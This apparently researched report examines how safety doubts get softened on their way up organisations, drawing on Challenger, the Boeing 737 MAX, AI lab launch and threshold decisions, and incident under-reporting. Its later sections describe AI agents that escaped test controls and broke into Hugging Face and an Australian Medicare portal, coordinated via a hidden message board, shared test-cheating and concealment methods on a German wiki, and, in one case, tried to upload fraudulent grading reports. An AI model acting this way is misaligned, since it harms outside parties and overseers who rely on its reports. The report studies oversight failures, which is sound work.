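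METR was uncertain about the acceleration too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and changing one assumption about how difficult the tasks were could move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. METR added that much of the evidence it saw, most of which Anthropic redacted, had more than one plausible interpretation.

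The choice of comparison period also affects the answer. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. An evaluator who hoped to stay under the threshold could emphasize an earlier period of fast progress, and would have a good argument, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. One who wanted to raise the alarm could use the slower average, and both reports could be accurate.

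Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold. Shortly before, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, but that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

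### Who left out the doubt?

In the public version of the August report, someone replaced an uncertain statement from the private version with a more reassuring one. This change happened between the company and the public, so it isn't an example of upward distortion, which happens between staff and their leaders. Whoever wrote the uncertain statement had put an unwelcome possibility on record inside the company.

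The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment, so they had presumably seen the doubts in the private version. If so, they knew more than the public did. That gap differs from upward distortion, which leaves leaders knowing less than their own staff. If anything, the comparison is mild evidence that people at Anthropic were willing to tell their leaders about a result close to the threshold.

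The public wording is still open to criticism. Anthropic told METR that it redacted parts of the November assessment to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A similar concern might explain why the August report withheld detailed figures. It is a weaker reason for omitting the statement that the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two, because that would have told a competitor very little beyond what Anthropic had already published.

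An investigator looking for shading between staff and leaders would need the drafts that came before the private version. It would be suspicious if the first draft gave a central estimate of 2.2 and the figure fell below 2, without any new evidence, as the report moved closer to the executives. No public document shows how the estimate developed. Shading would be expected to produce a number just under a threshold, but a company whose research is speeding up will also reach 1.97 before it reaches 2.

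Public wording could affect later assessments even if nobody shaded this one. An evaluator who wrote that the company had plausibly exceeded a factor of two, and then saw "not yet" in the published report, might infer that leaders preferred that answer. The evaluator might then write "not yet" in the first draft of the next assessment. The private and public versions would match, and an outside reviewer who compared them would find nothing wrong.

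## How could shading enter the decision that a model is ready to launch?

An evaluator can report that a result is uncertain, but the executives who read the report have to either release the model or hold it back. By then the company usually has a launch date, and many employees have planned their work around it. If someone softens a doubtful result at this stage, there may be no later step where anyone would notice.

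The best evidence on how launch decisions go wrong comes from spaceflight and aviation, where investigators questioned the people involved and read their internal documents. NASA and Boeing both had formal sign-off procedures and largely followed them. The public knows less about launches at AI labs, and much of what it knows comes from company statements and anonymous employees.

### How NASA signed off on Challenger

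The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in.

NASA's flight readiness review existed to catch problems like this. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. NASA's project managers and then the shuttle program manager reviewed those certificates. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight at headquarters chaired a final review. A management team took over for the last 48 hours and met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

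The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger's last flight. The reviews produced several inches of paper, but none of it mentioned the trouble with the O-rings. NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after an earlier flight returned with a damaged seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal launch constraint. He then waived it six times in a row. The program manager and the head of spaceflight didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

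Part of the explanation is how the booster project classified the damage. NASA logged every "anomaly" from a flight, and managers higher up had to review each one before closing it. The project didn't count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the log.

Project managers seem to have sincerely believed that the seals had plenty of margin. But the commission also criticized Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of passing them on, and it concluded that as the joint's problems got worse, NASA had minimized them in management briefings. This was upward distortion, but it may not have been anticipatory compliance, because these findings don't show that anyone at Marshall was guessing what headquarters wanted to hear.

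### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-ring seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had leaked past the main seals on that flight than on any other.

Thiokol raised this with Marshall in a short call, and two managers on the call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought the shuttle program manager should know. The decision belonged to his boss, Stanley Reinartz, who heard only "some questions and issues" and chose not to tell the program manager. Both men may have been honest about what they heard.

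In a longer call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. He also said that a 53°F limit might keep NASA from launching until April, although he doubted that anyone at Thiokol's end heard him.

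Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with photographs and a sketch until they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager in the room then told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching. Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

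Some of this was open pressure. Marshall had told Thiokol that its safety advice was appalling, and a manager had told an engineer to stop thinking like an engineer. The commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

But nobody at NASA told Thiokol to change its answer. Lund's testimony suggests that Thiokol's managers anticipated what NASA wanted. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening "the roles kind of switched", and Lund and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would fail. They couldn't, so they recommended launching. Lund said he realized only after several days that they had been working to a different standard. Nobody had announced that standard, and Thiokol's managers seem to have inferred it from how strongly Marshall objected to their first answer.

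The engineers could never have met that standard. Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals didn't fail, so any proof that they would all fail must have been wrong. Suppose each of six joints independently had a 5% chance of failing in the cold. The chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That is far too dangerous for a crewed flight, but an engineer asked about any one joint would have had to say it would probably hold. A safety team that has to prove a model dangerous before it can delay a launch is in the same position.

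Thiokol's managers may also have changed their minds honestly. Lund and the senior manager, Jerald Mason, remembered a calm discussion of the facts, and Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. The data were ambiguous because some gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. During the private discussion, someone brought up tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. These are real reasons, but the managers looked for them only after their customer had objected. They also didn't ask Boisjoly to help with the final chart.

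The dispute then went largely unreported to more senior managers, and this took no pressure. Around 11:30 p.m., about fifteen minutes after the argument over the O-rings ended, Mulloy phoned the program manager about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument. He told the commission that the matter was one for his own level and had been resolved, and that no rule required him to report it. At 5 a.m., Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter was settled in favor of launching.

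Everything Lucas heard was true. He had asked the evening before to be kept informed, so he hadn't discouraged bad news. He later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. That is easy to say after a disaster, but "resolved" still poorly described an argument in which the engineers hadn't changed their minds.

### Was the risk 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000?

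Feynman also reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's main engines, described earlier, showed the same kind of gap. One later summary attributed that gap to estimates becoming more favorable each time someone passed them to a superior, but Feynman's full list of engine estimates doesn't fit that explanation very well.

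| Who estimated the chance of engine failure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were about 33 times more optimistic than the NASA engineers who oversaw the engine. If each layer had simply softened what it heard from the one below, the manufacturer's engineers should have been among the most worried. The most pessimistic estimate came from the outsider, who probably had the least to gain from a favorable one, although four numbers are too few to establish a pattern.

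A NASA document supports the other explanation raised earlier, that management never started from the engineers' figures. According to the document, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If it meant that it ought to be, managers had mistaken a goal for an estimate, and they could have reached their figure without anyone shading a report.

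The shuttle's flight record couldn't establish which risk estimate was right. By Mulloy's count, the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's view much.

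Officials nevertheless treated past flights as proof of safety, and Feynman found that this gradually loosened their standards. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Since tests showed that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were never designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

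The engine's turbine blades had a similar history. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA apparently began by requiring sample engines to run without failure for twice the period it was certifying. After finding cracks at 1,375 seconds, it made that the limit. Defenders of the limit then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and no engine had failed by that definition.

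An AI lab could loosen its standards in much the same way. If it releases a model after a worrying result and nothing bad happens, staff may treat a similar result as normal for the next model. They wouldn't need to guess what executives wanted, because they could point to a successful launch.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

At NASA, the people who signed off on launches worked for the agency or its contractors. One possible remedy is to have some of them answer to a regulator instead. The FAA has done this for decades at aircraft manufacturers, including at Boeing for the 737 MAX.

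Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A new flight-control system that relied on a single sensor played a central part in both. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the FAA and Boeing both later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate. Boeing employees known as *authorized representatives* decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet its rules. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep the riskiest items for itself. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's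 Democratic staff wrote.

The staff found several cases in which representatives didn't tell the FAA about important safety issues because no rule required them to. Some had raised these issues inside Boeing. These representatives reversed the usual problem, because they were candid with the employer that could promote them but not with the regulator they were supposed to represent. They may have expected Boeing to disapprove if they went to the FAA, or they may just have followed the rules as written, and the committee's findings fit either explanation.

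There is better evidence that many of them felt pressure. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees in this program, and more than 520 took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of those (about 31% of the representatives who responded) had encountered it more than once. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about their two roles.

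The survey results that the committee published don't separate open pressure, such as a manager demanding a signature by Friday, from the pressure of a schedule, which can have the same effect without anyone demanding anything. The 39% figure also doesn't show how many representatives shaded a decision. It includes people who felt pressure and resisted it. It leaves out anyone who had adopted Boeing's view so fully that they no longer felt pressure, so a lower figure wouldn't necessarily have been reassuring.

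At a hearing in 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said 97% of surveyed employees understood how to report undue pressure, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers on how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. The training may have helped with open pressure. It is harder to see how a representative would report pressure from a deadline everyone accepted, or whom they would name.

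Some of the failures in the case involved no shading. The committee's staff concluded that senior FAA managers had sometimes overridden their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, including over the MAX's rudder cable. Those experts had given honest advice, as had Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft. In June 2018, he emailed the head of the 737 program to warn that exhausted employees were skipping established processes and to recommend stopping the production line. When the two met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop in such a situation. By his account, the program head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization.

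Boeing kept increasing production despite the warning. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. But an executive can ignore an accurate report, and colleagues who see that happen may shade the next one.

### The launch party for GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of its model GPT-4o in May 2024 is still one of the few AI launches about which employees have described the pressure in any detail. The launch is old by industry standards, and the company has changed its procedures several times since.

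GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use a recently adopted protocol for testing whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. The company's leaders set a May launch date. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One person said anonymously, "We basically failed at the process."

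An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed, saying that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

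The fallback makes the party look less damning, since there would have been a launch to celebrate either way. It was also a sensible way to reduce the pressure on testers, because an alarming result wouldn't have forced the company to cancel. It would have helped less with an ambiguous result, because testers who found something odd on the fifth day had no time to investigate and would have had to either call it alarming or let it go.

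The deadline was explicit pressure, and employees complained about it openly. The party invitation was subtler, reminding testers what everyone was hoping for before they had seen any results. Like the auditors in Wilks's experiment who heard the partner's opinion first, OpenAI's testers may have read the evidence with an answer in mind, but nobody has reported that any of them softened a finding. Many employees had expected the model to pass anyway, and "failed at the process" doesn't mean that it should have failed the tests.

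The short schedule also affected the people who reviewed the results. The testing team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyze them. Reviewers in a hurry probably rely more on the summary and look at less of the data, so any shading in the summary would influence them more.

OpenAI promised afterward to allow more time in future. The member of the testing team said that they were "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and that their reaction had been, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI had not yet made new rules. It announced more specific changes a year later, after a different kind of failure.

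### Good numbers and uneasy testers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and none of its pre-launch tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the update, a decision it described as "the wrong call."

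The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thinks this probably pushed the model toward agreeing with people. The tests also measured whether users liked the responses, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

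OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The two accounts may be compatible if the people on Slack weren't the ones filing test results, or if the channel discussed a problem that nobody formally reported. But if the tone team had identified the flattery before the launch, "slightly off" greatly understated what the team knew. Somebody could have softened the warning before it reached the people who made the decision, or OpenAI could have softened it later for the public. There isn't enough public evidence to choose between these explanations.

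Even a clear warning might not have stopped the launch, because the testers had only an impression to set against the data of the people who wanted to launch. Boisjoly had the same problem at Thiokol, where he admitted that he couldn't quantify his worry and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". In both cases, the people with doubts had to justify a delay, and nobody had to explain why the doubts were wrong.

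Leaders can also show what they want through the numbers they choose to track. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and HH did well on it. Employees wouldn't need to be told that objecting to HH meant objecting to growth. They could plausibly have shaded their reports in anticipation of what leaders wanted, but the testers did object. The decision looks more like a mistake about which evidence to trust than like shading.

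OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try certain models before release. These changes should make it easier for a tester with a bad feeling about a model to be heard.

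In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Companies are entitled to set such goals, and no one has shown that this one affected a safety test. But the two messages gave every tester a good idea of which results would be unwelcome, five months after OpenAI had promised to listen to testers' unease.

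### Who decides whether a rule applies?

During Thiokol's private discussion on the night before the Challenger launch, its representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, argued with Mulloy about what the rules required. McDonald understood that NASA had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours at 100 below zero. On Mulloy's reading, the launch would not break any rule, so nobody needed a waiver.

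AI labs have had similar disagreements. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what happened when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations.

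A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run extra safety evaluations, which had shown the launch to be safe. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

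That is a critic's inference, and Google's statement about the extra evaluations weakens the charge that it released something untested. A big gain in abstract reasoning needn't mean that a model is much better at anything dangerous. Google's first answer was still unconvincing. The test in the framework is whether performance has materially increased, and a score that more than doubles is hard to describe any other way. Even if Deep Think ran on the older model, it may have got much more out of that model, so the earlier tests would have covered Deep Think only if the testers had tried equally hard to draw out the model's abilities.

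No public evidence shows that anyone pressed Google's staff to decide that the old evaluations were enough, or that the staff guessed what their leaders wanted. The dispute shows only that somebody had to decide, and that one answer meant more work before a launch. If staff decide that an update isn't new enough to need an assessment, reviewers have no assessment to criticize.

OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having high capability in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company said it had no robust way to measure that ability. If so, staff had to judge whether the rule applied, and they could have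 decided either way.

In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A precise threshold doesn't help much if the company can decide afterward which models it covers.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has made the most direct statement about pressure on such judgments. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Everyone involved could work that out, so no executive would have had to say anything.

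Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He was in a good position to know, but people tend to underestimate such effects on themselves, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Its evaluators now have less reason to avoid unwelcome findings, though the company is also less obliged to act on them.

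## How could shading keep incidents out of reports?

News that a model has broken into somebody else's server may not reach the executives, even though a break-in is more definite than a tester's unease before launch. The news has to pass through several people, and each of them can decide in good faith that it isn't worth passing on.

### Four places to lose an event

An incident reaches senior leaders only if someone notices it and judges it reportable, a manager forwards the report, and someone rates it severe enough for senior people to read. Suppose 100 incidents occur and each of these four steps passes on 80% of what reaches it. Then 80 incidents remain after the first step, 64 after the second, 51 after the third, and 41 after the fourth. Leaders never hear about the other 59, even though no single step lost more than a fifth of what it received.

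The number of reports can also fall while the number of incidents rises. If 150 events occur the following year and each filter passes only 70%, about 36 get through. Leaders would see slightly fewer reports in a year when incidents rose by half.

Some events are also less likely to reach the leaders than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 events are blatant and have a 95% chance of passing each filter, while the other 50 are ambiguous and have a 65% chance. About 41 of the blatant events reach the leaders, but only 9 of the ambiguous ones. Leaders who read those 50 reports would think most incidents are easy to recognize, although half of the original 100 were ambiguous.

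Shading could act at any of the last three filters. An engineer might decide that an awkward event is just a bug, or a manager might rate it "moderate" because the executives are having a bad month. Shading could also affect the first filter, if someone who would prefer not to find problems decides how closely to look. But events can also be missing from reports because monitoring software fails to detect them, or because staff say little for fear of lawsuits and regulators. Counting the reports that reach the top isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible.

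### How much goes missing in other industries?

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count of the same events from a source that doesn't depend on the people who report them. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, found one at a large construction site in the northwestern United States. The 38 contractors there kept legally required injury logs, but a shared insurance program also held their workers' medical claims.

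The contractors logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The claims included another 10.90 per 100 that they should have logged but hadn't, so about 78% of the injuries were missing from the logs. Probst and colleagues also surveyed 1,390 employees about *safety climate*, roughly how seriously people think their company takes safety. Contractors with a poor climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one.

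With those percentages, comparing the logs could badly mislead someone. If two contractors each had 14 injuries per 100 workers, the one with the poor climate would log about 2.7 and the one with the good climate about 7.4, so the contractor with the good climate would look almost three times as dangerous. People already knew about the missing injuries, because the workers had seen a doctor and filed a claim. The companies left them out later, when deciding what to record.

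The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services made a similar comparison in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Physicians reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and identified cases in which medical care had caused harm. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether those cases were in their own reporting systems, and only about 14% were.

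Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't thought of 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Most of the loss therefore seems to have happened at the second filter, and fear of a superior needn't have played any part. But the administrators gave these explanations afterward to a government inspector, and it is more comfortable to say that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. The same office reported in 2025 that hospitals had still failed to capture about half of harm events.

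Neither study shows people adjusting numbers to suit a superior. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) comes closer to showing this. From 2004, China's central government gave each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths were often just below a ceiling and much less often just above it.

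Some officials near their ceiling may have saved lives late in the year by cracking down on dangerous driving or closing unsafe mines. But it is hard to control accidents precisely enough to produce a sharp break at one number, and much easier to control the reported count. Provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety reported larger falls in deaths. Some of that improvement may have been real, so the incentives could have both made people safer and made the statistics less reliable.

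This method needs many cases, because one figure just below a threshold, such as the speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, could easily arise by chance. Fisman and Wang could compare many provinces, years and types of accident. If AI labs published dozens of severity ratings, along with the scores behind them, researchers could look for the same pattern.

### When more reports are good news

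Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), expecting better-led teams to make fewer of them. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts and talking to staff, while nurses filled in questionnaires about their unit and its manager. The detected rates ranged from about 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days, but the units with better leadership had higher detected rates.

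She suspected that these units were just more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff. His ranking of how openly each unit discussed mistakes closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In some units nurses expected blame and kept quiet, while in others they treated an error as something everyone should know about.

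Eight units is a small sample, and some may have had more errors because their patients needed more drugs. But the finding fits the construction study. A low count can mean that few things go wrong or that few people report them, and a leader who rewards low counts may discourage reporting. Confidential reporting schemes in aviation try to avoid this by making it safer to speak up.

AI labs have an advantage over hospitals because they can record almost everything a model does and reread the records later. OpenAI has been doing this. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company published six incidents in mid-September 2026 and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 cases in which AI agents had ignored instructions or done things nobody had authorized, according to *OpenAI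 discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, so the longer list doesn't mean that its agents behaved worse in the fall. All four cases it added in mid-October dated from June, and it had been unaware of three of them until August or September. OpenAI chose to publish these cases, and anyone who uses the total to rank it below a lab that publishes nothing is making the mistake that Edmondson's study warns about.

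The delays do suggest that OpenAI's first filter worked badly. Software does much of the initial checking at a lab. It has no career incentive to shade its results, but it looks only for what someone designed it to find. In one of the two October cases that OpenAI rated "critical", a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader that assessed the model's research marked some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning.

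Reports may still be dishonest if models replace human reporters. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on October 6, a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

### Who knew about the agents before July?

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The unusually detailed public record shows that people at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several weeks earlier.

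In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that responders traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. By July 4, the agents' activity had caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team fixed what it had found, and the tests resumed.

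The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Yet responders had traced the June alert to the message board only eight days earlier. People had noticed the activity at least twice, but the information did not reach those who had to decide what to do about it.

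This is probably the clearest public example of a warning that didn't reach leaders at an AI lab. It isn't evidence of shading, though, because nobody has published what the May team wrote, whom it told or how it rated the problem. The team may have seen the activity as one more case of a model cheating on a test, a common problem known as *reward hacking*. NASA's booster project had likewise become used to damaged seals and stopped counting them as anomalies. The team may instead have raised a clear alarm that someone else ignored.

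The on-call staff had to choose between stopping an evaluation, which would cause immediate disruption, and letting it run, which seemed harmless. They might have worried about annoying the researchers who needed the results. They might also not have known that the agents could reach another company. An investigator could look for messages about how people would react to a stoppage, or for a severity rating that someone lowered without new evidence. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

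OpenAI has accepted part of the blame. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes its summary as saying that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also disclosed its role quickly. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the agents, they connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by July 21. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping quiet for long, but it later published a full technical report.

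### Three months to reach Canberra

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The prime minister's office heard about it three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released.

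| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

Missed detection explains the first and longest stage, since staff can't shade a report about something they haven't noticed. OpenAI found the breach only when its security team went back over what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

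The second stage is harder to explain. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company took at least another 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It may have been checking the facts, waiting for its lawyers or working through a backlog, since it was investigating many other incidents at the time. Someone may also have wanted to put off an unpleasant conversation. We can't tell which from the timeline. The Australian prime minister's complaint that it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026) would be fair in any case.

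OpenAI then emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had "identified", then said the model had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and offered a briefing.

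The email contained the important facts, but the word "vulnerability" suggested that someone had only found a flaw, when an AI agent had already used the flaw to get in. A security team that hears about a vulnerability naturally starts by checking whether it exists. Services Australia did this, and its chief information security officer gave other executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". If OpenAI had begun by saying that its agent had broken into a government server, the news might have reached a minister sooner.

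This could be shading by OpenAI toward an outside audience, but "vulnerability" is also the ordinary word to use in an email to that kind of inbox. The officials in Canberra had a good reason to repeat the word, because they hadn't yet confirmed anything. OpenAI and the officials could each have acted sensibly while the news became less alarming as it was passed up. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later examined both the government's and OpenAI's roles in the episode. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has sections on how agencies escalate incidents and share information.

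### The incident OpenAI didn't announce

The strongest allegations about pressure concern a German-language wiki for programmers. From May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site and used it to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding what they were doing. Independent researchers found the edits in late August. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter).

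Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some of the company's investigators had wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation "are false".

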